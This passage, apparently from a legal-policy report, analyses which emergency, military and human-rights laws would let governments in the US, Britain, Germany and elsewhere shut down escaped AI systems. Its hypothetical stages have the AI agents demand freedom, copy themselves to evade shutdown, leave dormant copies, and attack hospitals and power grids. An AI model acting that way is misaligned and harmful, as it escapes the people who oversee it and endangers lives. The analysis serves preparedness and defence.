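Before using force, a government could reduce the danger by showing the host state its evidence and asking it to act. However, the warning could leak and give the systems time to copy themselves elsewhere. A government would be more tempted to strike without asking the faster the systems can move.

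## Which emergency powers could the United States use?

An American president could probably send troops against a campaign like Stage 3, but would have more trouble ordering a data centre to switch off. Congress wrote the laws on deploying troops at home to deal with crowds and rebels, and it wrote the main emergency statutes to deal with foreign threats, wartime production and disasters. None of these laws gives the president a clear, general power to shut down AI systems.

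### The Insurrection Act

Soldiers may not normally act as police in the United States. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to execute the law unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly authorised it. The most important authorisation is the Insurrection Act, a chapter of five short sections in the U.S. Code's *Insurrection* (2023). Three of them set out when the President may use the armed forces and the militia, which today mostly means the National Guard:

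- Section 251: an insurrection against a state's own government, if the state's legislature asks for help, or its governor when the legislature cannot meet.
- Section 252: "unlawful obstructions, combinations, or assemblages, or rebellion against the authority of the United States", if the President considers that they make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.
- Section 253: "any insurrection, domestic violence, unlawful combination, or conspiracy" that obstructs federal law, or that deprives people of constitutional rights the state can't or won't protect.

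Under section 254, the President must also issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to "disperse and retire peaceably to their abodes". Section 255 extends the Act to Guam and the Virgin Islands.

The Insurrection Act covers more than rebellion. President Eisenhower used it in 1957 to enforce court orders on school desegregation in Little Rock, and President Johnson used it in 1967 during riots in Detroit. Invoking it doesn't impose martial law. The courts stay open, and the troops help enforce ordinary law.

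The Act would briefly have fitted an AI campaign better. In 2006 Congress rewrote section 253 to let the President use troops after a natural disaster or a terrorist attack, but it restored the older wording in January 2008.

### What courts count as a rebellion

In June 2025 President Trump called 4,000 members of the California National Guard into federal service during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles. He relied on 10 U.S.C. 12406 rather than the Insurrection Act. That law lets the President call up the Guard if a foreign nation has invaded or may be about to, if there is a rebellion or a danger of one against the federal government, or if the President is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". He argued in a memorandum that protests and violence were "a form of rebellion" to the extent that they directly inhibited the execution of the laws.

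Charles Breyer, a federal district judge in the Northern District of California, rejected that argument five days later in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025). The statute does not define rebellion, so he consulted dictionaries from around 1903, when Congress passed the law. He concluded that a rebellion must be violent, armed, organised, open and avowed, and that it must oppose the government as a whole rather than a single law or issue. Some people in Los Angeles had thrown rocks, fireworks and mangoes at officers, and there was at least one Molotov cocktail. But Breyer had no evidence of firearms or organised violence, and the protests were about one issue.

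In a similar case about Chicago, the government proposed a much wider definition of rebellion, "deliberate resistance to the government's laws and authority". The Seventh Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, largely accepted Breyer's definition, adding that rebels "at least use deliberate, organized violence to resist governmental authority". It deferred heavily to the President on the facts but not on the meaning of the word. It called its view tentative because the case was at an early stage.

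The Supreme Court did not decide what counts as a rebellion in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), because by then the government was relying only on the third situation. The majority held that "regular forces" probably means the military. On that reading, the President can call up the Guard on that ground only if he has legal authority to enforce the law with regular soldiers but is unable to do so with them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result but not all the reasoning, pointed out that the ruling did not address the Insurrection Act. He thought the ruling might lead presidents to use regular soldiers more and the Guard less.

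In the most recent ruling, on 23 October 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, decided the Los Angeles case against the President by two votes to one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). The majority found that sporadic attacks during protests were not an organised uprising against the federal government, according to the conservative news site RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026). Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports that the majority held that calling the attacks a rebellion fell outside a "range of honest judgment". Judge Mark Bennett dissented because he thought the court should not have ruled after the government asked to drop its appeal. Chief Judge Murguia (2026) recorded in *Oregon v. Trump*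 that the government had also moved in January to dismiss its appeals over troops in Portland.

These judges agree fairly closely on what a rebellion is, but the Supreme Court could still disagree with them.

### Would AI systems be rebels?

At Stage 1 the AI agents have rebelled only in the popular sense, because they have hurt nobody. Stage 2 is violent in its effects, but it is doubtful that it is "armed", because the dictionary definitions Breyer used were about weapons. He accepted for the sake of argument that people with fireworks and chairs were armed in the 1903 sense, but called that a "questionable premise". A program that cuts off a hospital's power is more dangerous than a chair, but it is further from what Congress meant by arms. The drones seized at Stage 3 would remove that doubt.

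Months of coordinated attacks would also be good evidence of organisation. If investigators could establish that the attackers wrote the manifesto from Stage 1, a government lawyer could use it to help show that the revolt was open and avowed, even though the manifesto had no effect as a declaration of war.

It is less clear that the systems would be opposing the government as a whole. They want to end human control over themselves and might not care who governs everyone else, so the dispute could be over a single issue, like the immigration raids. But systems that accept no human control also accept no law, which makes their demand closer to secession than to a complaint about one policy. The second reading seems better at Stage 3, when they are fighting the state's forces, though a court could choose either.

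The word "subject" is harder to apply to an AI system. The 1891 edition of Black's Law Dictionary defined rebellion as resistance "committed by a subject", and a dictionary of 1900 described it as renouncing a government "to which one owes allegiance". Breyer quoted both definitions but did not include allegiance in his four requirements, presumably because nobody doubted that the protesters were people. An AI system owes allegiance to nobody, and the law treats it as property. The Seventh Circuit's word "deliberate" is similarly hard to apply, though a court might accept evidence of planning.

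Machines alone therefore probably cannot commit a rebellion in the ordinary 1903 meaning of the word. At Stage 4, the human supporters could commit one by taking up arms against the government in an organised way, and nobody would then need to decide whether software has allegiances.

The President could also rely on other terms in the Insurrection Act. "Combinations" and "conspiracy" ordinarily mean people acting together, but "domestic violence", which here means serious disorder inside a state, need not depend on who causes it. Under section 253 the violence must obstruct federal law, and months of attacks on power stations and federal buildings would do that. This is an argument by analogy, and section 254 counts against it because it requires a proclamation ordering insurgents to disperse and go home, which programs can't do. A president could still issue the proclamation, and any human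 accomplices could obey it.

Judges might be slow to interfere. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a case about a militiaman who refused to serve in the War of 1812, the Supreme Court held that the decision to call out the militia "belongs exclusively to the President". The Seventh Circuit read that narrowly, observing that Britain had actually invaded and that the case was about whether a militiaman, rather than a court, could overrule the President. But section 252, unlike the Guard statute, applies whenever the President "considers" that its conditions exist. The *Prize Cases* also left it to the President to decide when a rebellion had become a war. Even judges who refused to let the President use the Guard to protect federal staff and property during protests would probably hesitate to stop soldiers from shooting at drones that had been killing people for weeks.

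The President might also use soldiers without any statute, by claiming inherent constitutional authority. Just Security identifies this claim and the Insurrection Act as two routes that remained after the Illinois ruling, but warns that the court's reasoning creates new obstacles to both. Presidents have long claimed that their inherent authority includes a "protective power" to defend federal staff, property and functions with the regular armed forces. That power would cover a federal courthouse or a military base, but most American hospitals and power stations are not federal property.

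### Powers that need no rebellion

A president who wanted to avoid the argument about rebels could declare a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency, so it would cover Stage 2 and perhaps Stage 1. The declaration only makes available the powers in more than a hundred other statutes, and the President has to name the ones he is using. One statute allows him to call up as many as a million reservists for up to two years. An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and Congress can end it sooner by passing a law, which the President may veto. The main weakness of using these powers against an AI campaign is that Congress wrote none of those other statutes with runaway software in mind.

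The best-known emergency power is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most American sanctions. The President can use it only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. He may then block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. If the AI systems rented servers through a company abroad, he could forbid Americans to deal with that company. The Act would be of little use against American systems on American servers, which could easily be the situation in Stages 1 to 3.

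IEEPA also exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly on that ground, and people who share a downloadable AI model might argue that its files are informational too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in another way, holding by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to impose tariffs. The decision doesn't affect ordinary sanctions, but it suggests that a president would struggle to persuade a court that the same general word let him close American data centres.

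Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closest to a power to switch off networks. If the President proclaims a national emergency, he may close radio stations or take control of them. To close wired communications, which carry most internet traffic, he must proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". Congress added the power over wired communications in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

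A "threat of war" most naturally means a threat of war with another country, so a liberation campaign would not qualify in Stages 1 to 3. A president could make the proclamation anyway and leave the network owners to challenge it in court. It is also unclear whether a data centre is a "facility or station for wire communication". A building that routes messages might be one, but a building full of processors running a model looks more like a factory. Closing networks could also cut off hospitals and the engineers trying to restore their power. No president is known to have used the section to close any part of the internet.

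Cutting off the electricity might be easier. Since 2015 the Federal Power Act has let the President identify a "grid security emergency", after which the energy secretary can issue orders to the owners, operators and users of critical electrical infrastructure. The orders last up to 15 days and can be renewed. An electronic attack that endangers the grid can be grounds for an emergency, so Stage 2 might well qualify, and the secretary could conceivably order a large data centre to be disconnected. However, an electronic attack must be a "malicious act", and it is debatable whether a machine can be malicious. The orders must also protect the grid, so the secretary could not use them against a data centre whose AI systems were attacking only hospital computers.

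The President can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 without declaring an emergency. He can make companies put government orders first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities, when he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence. By law, national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so after Stage 2 he could send generators, transformers and perhaps computing power where they were most needed. The Act also lets him demand information. President Biden used this power in a 2023 order that made companies report on the training of powerful AI models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act is much better suited to making a company supply something than to making it stop doing something. Lawyers could argue that allocating a data centre to the government includes taking it away from an AI system, but nobody has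 tested that argument in court.

At Stage 2 the Stafford Act would probably help more than any of these. It lets the President provide federal help when state and local efforts are not enough to save lives and protect property, normally after a governor asks. He could send medical teams, generators and money, and soldiers could do urgent work such as clearing debris for up to ten days. A blackout caused by software would count as an "emergency", but might not count as a "major disaster", which for man-made events covers only fire, flood and explosion. The emergency category is broader but provides less money. The Act gives no authority over the systems that caused the damage.

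Federal agencies would also follow a 2016 presidential directive on cyber incidents, under which the FBI leads the investigation, CISA helps victims protect and repair their systems, and the intelligence agencies provide support. This response could begin at Stage 1 and doesn't require agreement about whether the attacker is a person. But the directive only divides up work the agencies already have authority to do. The federal guidance on SI control incidents also gives no agency a new power to intervene.

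### When the President needs Congress

None of these statutes authorises a war. Presidents may repel an attack on the country without waiting for Congress, so congressional approval matters less for fighting machines at home than for bombing them abroad.

For operations abroad, the Justice Department asks whether the operation serves important national interests and whether its expected "nature, scope and duration" would make it a war in the constitutional sense, which only Congress can authorise. In a 2011 opinion on air strikes in Libya, the department said such a war would generally require "prolonged and substantial military engagements", typically with significant risk to American troops over a substantial period. The planned strikes involved no ground troops, so the department concluded President Obama did not need Congress's approval. It applied the same test to strikes on Syria in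 2018.

A missile strike on a foreign data centre at Stage 4 would easily pass the test, and so might months of attacks by drones and military hackers, because no American would be near the fighting. The test gives much more weight to the danger to American soldiers than to the danger to everyone else, which is a serious weakness. The department did consider the risk of escalation in Syria, and a strike on a nuclear-armed state might fail because of that risk. The test is the executive branch's view of its own powers, and neither Congress nor the courts have to accept it.

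Congress tried to set a firmer limit in the War Powers Resolution of 1973. The President must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities", and must withdraw them after 60 days, or up to 90 if their safety requires it, unless Congress has authorised the operation. The resolution doesn't define hostilities, and in 2011 Obama's lawyers argued that the bombing of Libya no longer counted as hostilities under it, partly because American troops were in little danger.

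Stage 3 lasts for months, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit could matter. The provision that starts the 60-day period is not expressly confined to fighting abroad, although Congress was thinking of wars like Vietnam. A president who had invoked the Insurrection Act would argue that the troops were enforcing the law, or that Congress had already authorised their use. The second argument is weaker, because under the resolution a statute counts as authorisation only if it expressly states that it is meant to.

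The 2001 authorisation for force does not cover AI systems seeking their own freedom, because Congress aimed it at those behind al-Qaeda's attacks and those who sheltered them. Successive administrations have extended it to "associated forces", but these are organised armed groups that joined al-Qaeda's fight against the United States. In 2018 Congress approved military cyber operations, but only against active cyberattack campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. A president who wanted clear authority for a long campaign against AI systems would have to ask Congress for a new law.

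### The powers at each stage

The table assumes that the campaign takes place in the United States. Several answers rely on analogy, because nobody has used these laws against AI systems.

| Power | Stage 1: demand, no harm | Stage 2: one deadly day | Stage 3: months of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurrection Act | Very unlikely | Doubtful, since it ends so soon | Arguable, as "domestic violence" |
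| Guard call-up for rebellion | No | Unlikely | Doubtful without human rebels |
| National emergency declaration | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| IEEPA | Only if substantially foreign | Only if substantially foreign | Only if substantially foreign |
| Section 706 | Radio possible, cables no | Radio yes, cables doubtful | Radio yes, cables if "threat of war" fits |
| Grid security emergency | Only if the grid is in imminent danger | Probably, if the act is "malicious" | Probably, while the grid is at risk |
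| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, to demand information | Yes, for equipment and repairs | Yes, for equipment and repairs |
| Stafford Act | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber incident coordination | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Who could order a shutdown?

At Stage 1 the quickest solution would be for the developer and the hosting companies to disconnect the AI agents voluntarily, which they would usually have good reason to do. The government would need a legal power if a company refused, could not be found, or believed its servers were free of the agents. This could happen often, because private companies own almost 94 per cent of the computing power in the United States, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers.

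Investigators could ask a judge for a warrant to help remove copies of an AI system. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete hackers' tools remotely from hundreds of privately owned email servers, in many cases before the owners knew the tools were there. But a warrant ordinarily requires probable cause that a crime has occurred, and if no human intended the AI system's break-in, there may have been no crime. Prosecutors would probably look for a crime by a person, such as helping the system to escape, and they might not find one in time.

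Section 253 of the Insurrection Act would be a bolder route. It lets the President suppress domestic violence with the militia, the armed forces or "any other means", and his lawyers could argue that this includes ordering a data centre to switch off. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute authorised it. Here the President could at least cite section 253. The argument is plausible at Stage 3 for a data centre from which attacks were coming, but it would be much weaker as a basis for closing every large data centre as a precaution.

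In October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", but a presidential body can use only the powers the President already has. Only Congress could grant a clear power to close private data centres, either in the defence authorisation for 2027 or in a separate law.

Earlier American proposals gave most of the responsibility to developers. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required companies to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would bar companies from deploying advanced systems without first putting them through a federal testing programme. Such testing might prevent a campaign, but it would be little help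 against copies already running on other people's machines.

Egan and colleagues found that the federal government's 2025 plan for AI left open questions about legal authority, and that many of its measures needed additional legal authorities. They recommended preparing policies for particular AI emergencies in advance so that officials could act quickly, and holding regular exercises with companies. They did not call for a large new regulator. They also argued that a badly handled disaster could turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power.

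Gruetzemacher's response plan for serious accidents includes emergency shutdowns by regulators, controls on computing power and splitting up the national network. American law currently offers only partial substitutes. The plan also requires officials to eliminate the threat before they lift any restrictions, because an adversarial system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again. Finding them all might take far longer than 15 days, so the government would have to keep renewing its orders during a quiet period when the public wanted its services back.

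A broad shutdown power would also be dangerous. In 2010 a Senate bill would have let the President impose emergency measures on critical private networks during a cyber emergency. Opponents called it an "internet kill switch" and warned that a president could use it to silence critics. The bill never became law. The same objection applies to AI, especially if a president could shut down a rival's data centre or a news organisation's servers by declaring that an AI system was out of control. A narrower law could require evidence that particular systems were causing serious harm, limit each order to the machines involved and let a judge review it within days. It could also apply without proof of malice, rebellion or a threat of war, so officials could act at Stage 2 while investigators were still establishing who was responsible.

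## How would other countries declare an emergency, and what limits would human rights law set?

The British government could take emergency powers at Stage 2 without knowing who or what had caused the deaths. The German government would have trouble treating even the attacks at Stage 3 as an insurrection. This is mostly because emergency laws are worded differently. An AI campaign easily fits laws that describe harm, but it doesn't fit well with those that describe an enemy, usually rebels or a foreign army. Under either kind of law, human rights treaties would limit what the government could do to people, but they don't protect the AI systems.

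### Laws that describe the harm

Under the United Kingdom's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, an emergency can be anything that threatens "serious damage to human welfare" or to the environment, or war or terrorism that seriously endangers security. Torbay Council's summary of the Act lists the kinds of damage to human welfare, which include loss of life and disruption to energy supplies, communications and health services. Stage 2 would involve at least three of these in one day. That definition governs local planning. The part of the Act on emergency powers uses nearly the same words, but the threat must be to the whole country or to one of its nations or regions.

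Ministers can rely on the wording about human welfare, which does not require a culprit, so they do not have to call the campaign terrorism. If they had to, lawyers would argue about whether software can pursue a political or ideological cause, which the British definition of terrorism requires.

Emergency regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can, including requisitioning or destroying property and deploying troops. Ministers could probably use them to switch off a data centre if ordinary law was too slow or too weak. The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires whoever makes the regulations to be satisfied that they are appropriate, in "due proportion" to the emergency and compatible with human rights. They expire after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them, though ministers can make new ones. The government did not use these powers even during the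 COVID-19 pandemic, when it relied on other statutes.

In France, the cabinet can declare a state of emergency over serious breaches of public order or events grave enough to count as a "public calamity", but only Parliament can extend it beyond 12 days. Australia's National Emergency Declaration Act 2020 covers nationally significant harm, including disruption to an essential service, but a declaration mainly makes existing powers easier to use. Article 35 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows the armed forces to help after a natural disaster or an especially grave accident. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2006 that an "accident" can be something a person caused on purpose, so officials would not have to establish whether the AI systems intended the harm.

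China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm to society. It divides them into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security events. Stage 2 would qualify as an emergency, but officials would have to decide whether it was an accident or a public security event, which could affect which agency led the response. A national emergency plan issued in 2025 lists AI safety as a risk alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. The British, French, German and Australian laws do not mention AI, but their wording is broad enough that a mention is hardly necessary.

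### Laws that describe an enemy

Article 87a(4) of Germany's Basic Law lets the government use soldiers against "organised and militarily armed insurgents" if the existence or democratic order of the federation or one of its states is in imminent danger and the police cannot cope. The government must stop using them if either chamber of parliament demands it. At Stage 3, the seized drones might count as military arms, and coordinated attacks would be evidence of organisation. But an "insurgent" is ordinarily a person who rises against the state, so the term raises the same difficulty as "rebellion" in American law. Human supporters who took up arms at Stage 4 would fit it much better.

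Article 115a covers a "state of defence", which exists when federal territory is under armed attack or about to be. Declaring one requires a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag, the lower house, and the consent of the upper house, and it transfers command of the armed forces from the defence minister to the chancellor. Lawyers generally read the article as covering only attacks from outside the country, so attacks by AI systems inside Germany would not qualify. At Stage 4, the government could argue that attacks by drones crossing the border do qualify.

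Germany would probably have to rely on the disaster provision in Article 35 of its constitution. In 2012 the Constitutional Court accepted that soldiers might use military weapons under this article, but only in exceptional situations of catastrophic proportions. It did not want governments to use the disaster rules to avoid the restrictions on fighting insurgents. Months of deadly drone attacks could well be catastrophic enough. In 2006 the court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. One of its main objections was that this would kill innocent passengers, which would not apply to shooting at drones.

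France's state of siege, which transfers police powers to the military, requires imminent danger from a foreign war or an "armed insurrection". No president has declared one since the present constitution took effect in 1958. A government facing Stage 3 could declare an ordinary state of emergency instead, so it would have little reason to argue about whether machines can mount an insurrection.

Australia's rules for calling out the defence force are more flexible. The Governor-General, acting on ministers' advice, can call out troops to protect federal interests or a state from "domestic violence", a phrase that comes from the 1901 constitution and also appears in the American Insurrection Act. Parliament has not defined the phrase or required the attackers to be people. Months of drone attacks could therefore arguably qualify, but it is more doubtful that a day of disruption by software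 would.

### Orders to switch off AI systems

An emergency declaration might not set out how officials could stop an AI system, and British politicians have been arguing about whether to create a specific power to do so. The Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update Britain's rules on protecting essential services. The clause would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system it ran, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a "catastrophic risk".

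The clause covers harm by "autonomous or non-autonomous means", so ministers would not have to find out whether a human was giving the orders. Ministers would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to install equipment for obeying a shutdown order and rehearse using it. If officials enforced these requirements by entering a site or turning off systems themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

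The proposal might not cover an experimental model that escaped from a laboratory, because it counts an AI system as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. The agent in the Medicare breach was an internal system of this kind, so the clause might miss the sort of case it was meant to cover.

Eleven MPs backed the clause, but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The official record, Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), shows the Commons debated it in June. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, calling it a "vital safety net", as ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported.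 Ministers rejected that too, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

The government also argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. That is true and would matter at Stage 4, but it is a better argument against banning AI than against switching off particular British machines while they are attacking hospitals. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, makes a more practical objection. Large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so stopping everything because of one agent could do more damage than the agent did. It recommends revoking the agent's passwords and cutting off its network access instead. This would be the better first step, though it depends on knowing which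 agent is responsible.

Ministers instead tabled an amendment on 19 October to help the government understand how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Jack Miller of the company HelmGuard writes in *Cyber security* that it covers incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government could use the clause to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, but even on that reading it could not use the clause to shut anything down.

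Another part of the Bill would let ministers give directions to regulated organisations for national security, according to Hansard. Ministers might be able to use this power to make a data centre disconnect certain machines, though that reading is untested. The Bill would regulate only data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if they serve only their owner, so ministers might be unable to use the power against agents on smaller sites.

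The British position could still change. In September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) says the government's cyber and AI security bodies are also working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. At about the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* that humans "must always retain control over AI systems". But at that point ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the Bill as "upcoming", and no general shutdown power for AI had been added.

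Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, and it can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. The Commission can use Article 93 to take a model off the market, but not to order a data centre to cut its electricity. A provider that had lost control of its agents could not recall them.

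The Act also requires "high-risk" AI systems, including some that help run power and water supplies, to have a "stop" button or something similar. The EU has postponed this requirement until December 2027. A stop button would help the hospital or power company using the system, but it would be of little use against agents that had copied themselves elsewhere.

Australia has something closer to a shutdown power. After a serious cyber incident, the home affairs minister can authorise directions to owners of critical infrastructure, which includes data storage and processing. If an owner is unwilling or unable to act, the Australian Signals Directorate can intervene directly, for example by disconnecting a computer. Parliament wrote these powers with hackers in mind, but they focus more on what is happening to the infrastructure than on who is doing it.

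China's Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in an area during a major public security event, if the central government approves. After deadly riots in Xinjiang in 2009, the authorities cut most of the region's internet access for about ten months.

### When a state may suspend rights

Many emergency measures restrict people's rights without suspending them. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, and the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may limit freedom of expression when this is lawful and necessary for an aim such as public safety. The state needs to suspend some of its obligations, which lawyers call derogation, only if its measures go beyond what the treaties ordinarily allow.

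Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights permits a state to suspend some of its obligations in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation" and that the state has officially proclaimed. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights uses a similar test and expressly mentions war. Under both treaties, the measures can go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and the state must notify the other parties through an international official. Neither treaty requires a human enemy. In 2001 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, discussed natural catastrophes and major industrial accidents as possible grounds, but said the state would still have to show a threat to the life of the nation.

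The European Court of Human Rights explained that test in 1961, in a case about Ireland's detention of a suspected IRA member. The test required an exceptional crisis that affected the whole population and threatened the organised life of the community. The court accepted that IRA violence met it, and has usually deferred to governments since then on whether an emergency exists. In 2009 it accepted that Britain had faced one after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although al-Qaeda had not yet carried out an attack in Britain. Lord Hoffmann had dissented on this point in an earlier British ruling in the same litigation, arguing that terrorism, however serious, did not threaten the nation's existence as a civil community.

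Stage 1 would not meet this test, because nobody is hurt and a demand does not disrupt the life of the community. Stage 2 might, if the disruption was national and there was good evidence that another attack was coming. A local failure that engineers had already repaired probably would not. By Stage 3, a government could make a strong case that the test was met.

Meeting the test would not justify every measure. Britain lost the 2009 case because it had detained foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely while leaving British suspects free, which the court found disproportionate and discriminatory. After an AI attack, a government that locked up foreign engineers without trial but only questioned engineers who were its own citizens would be open to a similar objection.

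States can never suspend the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment. They cannot suspend the right to life either, though the European Convention makes an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war. The Covenant also bars states from suspending several other rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion. A government could therefore prosecute someone for helping the AI systems to attack a hospital, but not merely for believing that the systems deserved freedom. If publishing the Stage 1 demand was legal at the time, the government could not prosecute the person who posted it under a law Parliament passed later.

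China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The European Convention applies only to its member states, so Australia is bound only by the Covenant. Neither treaty protects AI systems, so a system could not complain under them about being switched off. The Covenant's rights belong to human beings. The European Convention also protects companies, so a company that owned a data centre could complain about losing its property.

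### An internet shutdown at Stage 2

Suppose that on the day of the blackout a government cuts public internet access nationwide to stop the AI systems communicating. This might help if the systems were sending commands to thousands of infected machines over the public network. It would do much less against copies already running in hospital computers, or in data centres with private connections, because they could continue without new instructions.

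The harm to people would be more certain. Hospitals that had just lost power would struggle to find beds elsewhere, call in staff or look up patients' records. In 2022 the UN human rights office said that internet shutdowns can leave hospitals unable to reach their doctors in an emergency. People might also be unable to call for help, pay for food or find out where it was safe to go. If officials could foresee that the shutdown would kill patients, they would have to consider the right to life, which they could not suspend.

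The government would therefore need evidence that the shutdown would work and that no narrower measure would. In 2012 the European Court ruled against Turkey for blocking everything on Google Sites, a web-hosting service, to block one website. In 2025 France's highest administrative court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in blocking TikTok in New Caledonia during riots in 2024. The court accepted that a block could be lawful in exceptional circumstances, but this one was total, had no fixed end, and began before the government had tried alternatives. Each case involved only one service, so a nationwide shutdown would be much harder to defend.

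At Stage 2, officials might instead isolate hospital networks, disconnect the servers sending the commands, or block one type of traffic. To choose among these options, they would need to know what the systems were doing. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), a guide for organisations, warns that when operators can stop an AI system but cannot identify the cause of a problem, they tend to take excessive countermeasures. A government that cut off a whole country because it could not find the responsible servers would be making the same mistake on a much larger scale.

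A court might accept an internet shutdown of a few hours while people were dying and the evidence was poor. It would be much less likely to accept one that continued after the attacks had stopped, even if the government could not prove it had found every dormant copy of the AI. The UN Human Rights Committee says that emergency measures must be temporary and that their main aim must be a return to normal. Keeping everyone offline until the government was certain that no copies remained would not meet that requirement, but the government could restore the internet and continue searching.

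## How would armed forces have to treat AI systems and their human supporters?

In an armed conflict, soldiers could destroy hostile AI systems much as they destroy enemy trucks, without giving them a chance to surrender. They would have to spare human supporters who surrendered and treat prisoners humanely. But the supporters would have no legal right to fight, so the government could prosecute them even for attacks on soldiers. All of this assumes an armed conflict exists at Stage 3 or 4, which is doubtful while the other side has no human members.

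### AI systems as objects

The law of armed conflict puts every person in a category, such as combatant or civilian, and treats everything else as an object. In a war between states, combatants may fight, and they become prisoners of war if captured. The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 defines prisoners of war as "persons" in certain categories, so a captured AI system could not be one. An army that seized a server with a hostile system on it would have seized equipment. It could copy, study or delete the software, though it might owe the server's owner compensation.

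The law does not recognise surrender by a machine. Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, soldiers must not attack "a person" who clearly shows an intention to surrender. If the AI systems broadcast a message of surrender, that rule would not oblige the army to stop firing at their servers. But if the AI systems really stopped attacking, destroying the servers might no longer bring any military advantage, and the army would then have no lawful reason to bomb them. A commander might also accept the surrender to save lives.

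Because AI systems have no legal duties, they could not commit war crimes. A human fighter who fakes a surrender to kill his captors commits a war crime called perfidy. If an AI system did the same, nobody could be tried unless a person had arranged it.

American officers wrote US Strategic Command's CONPLAN 8888, a plan for war against zombies, as a classroom exercise in fighting a non-human enemy. According to the Hoover Institution's *CONPLAN 8888 (Counter-Zombie Dominance)* (2011), junior officers wrote it to learn the military's formal planning process, and the fictitious scenario let them avoid using classified information or naming real countries. In a passage quoted in All That's Interesting's *CONOP 8888*, the officers wrote that the law regulates military operations only where human and animal life are concerned, and that there are "almost no restrictions" on hostile actions against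 zombies or "organic-robotic entities".

That trainee's summary is not a legal opinion, and it overstates the law. An army cannot lawfully destroy civilian property just because the property isn't alive. It must also consider everyone who might be near the target or depend on it.

### A strike on a shared data centre

Data centres have already been attacked in a war. At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes this as probably the first direct military attack on one of the big American cloud companies. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacks disrupted services at banks, and that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities".

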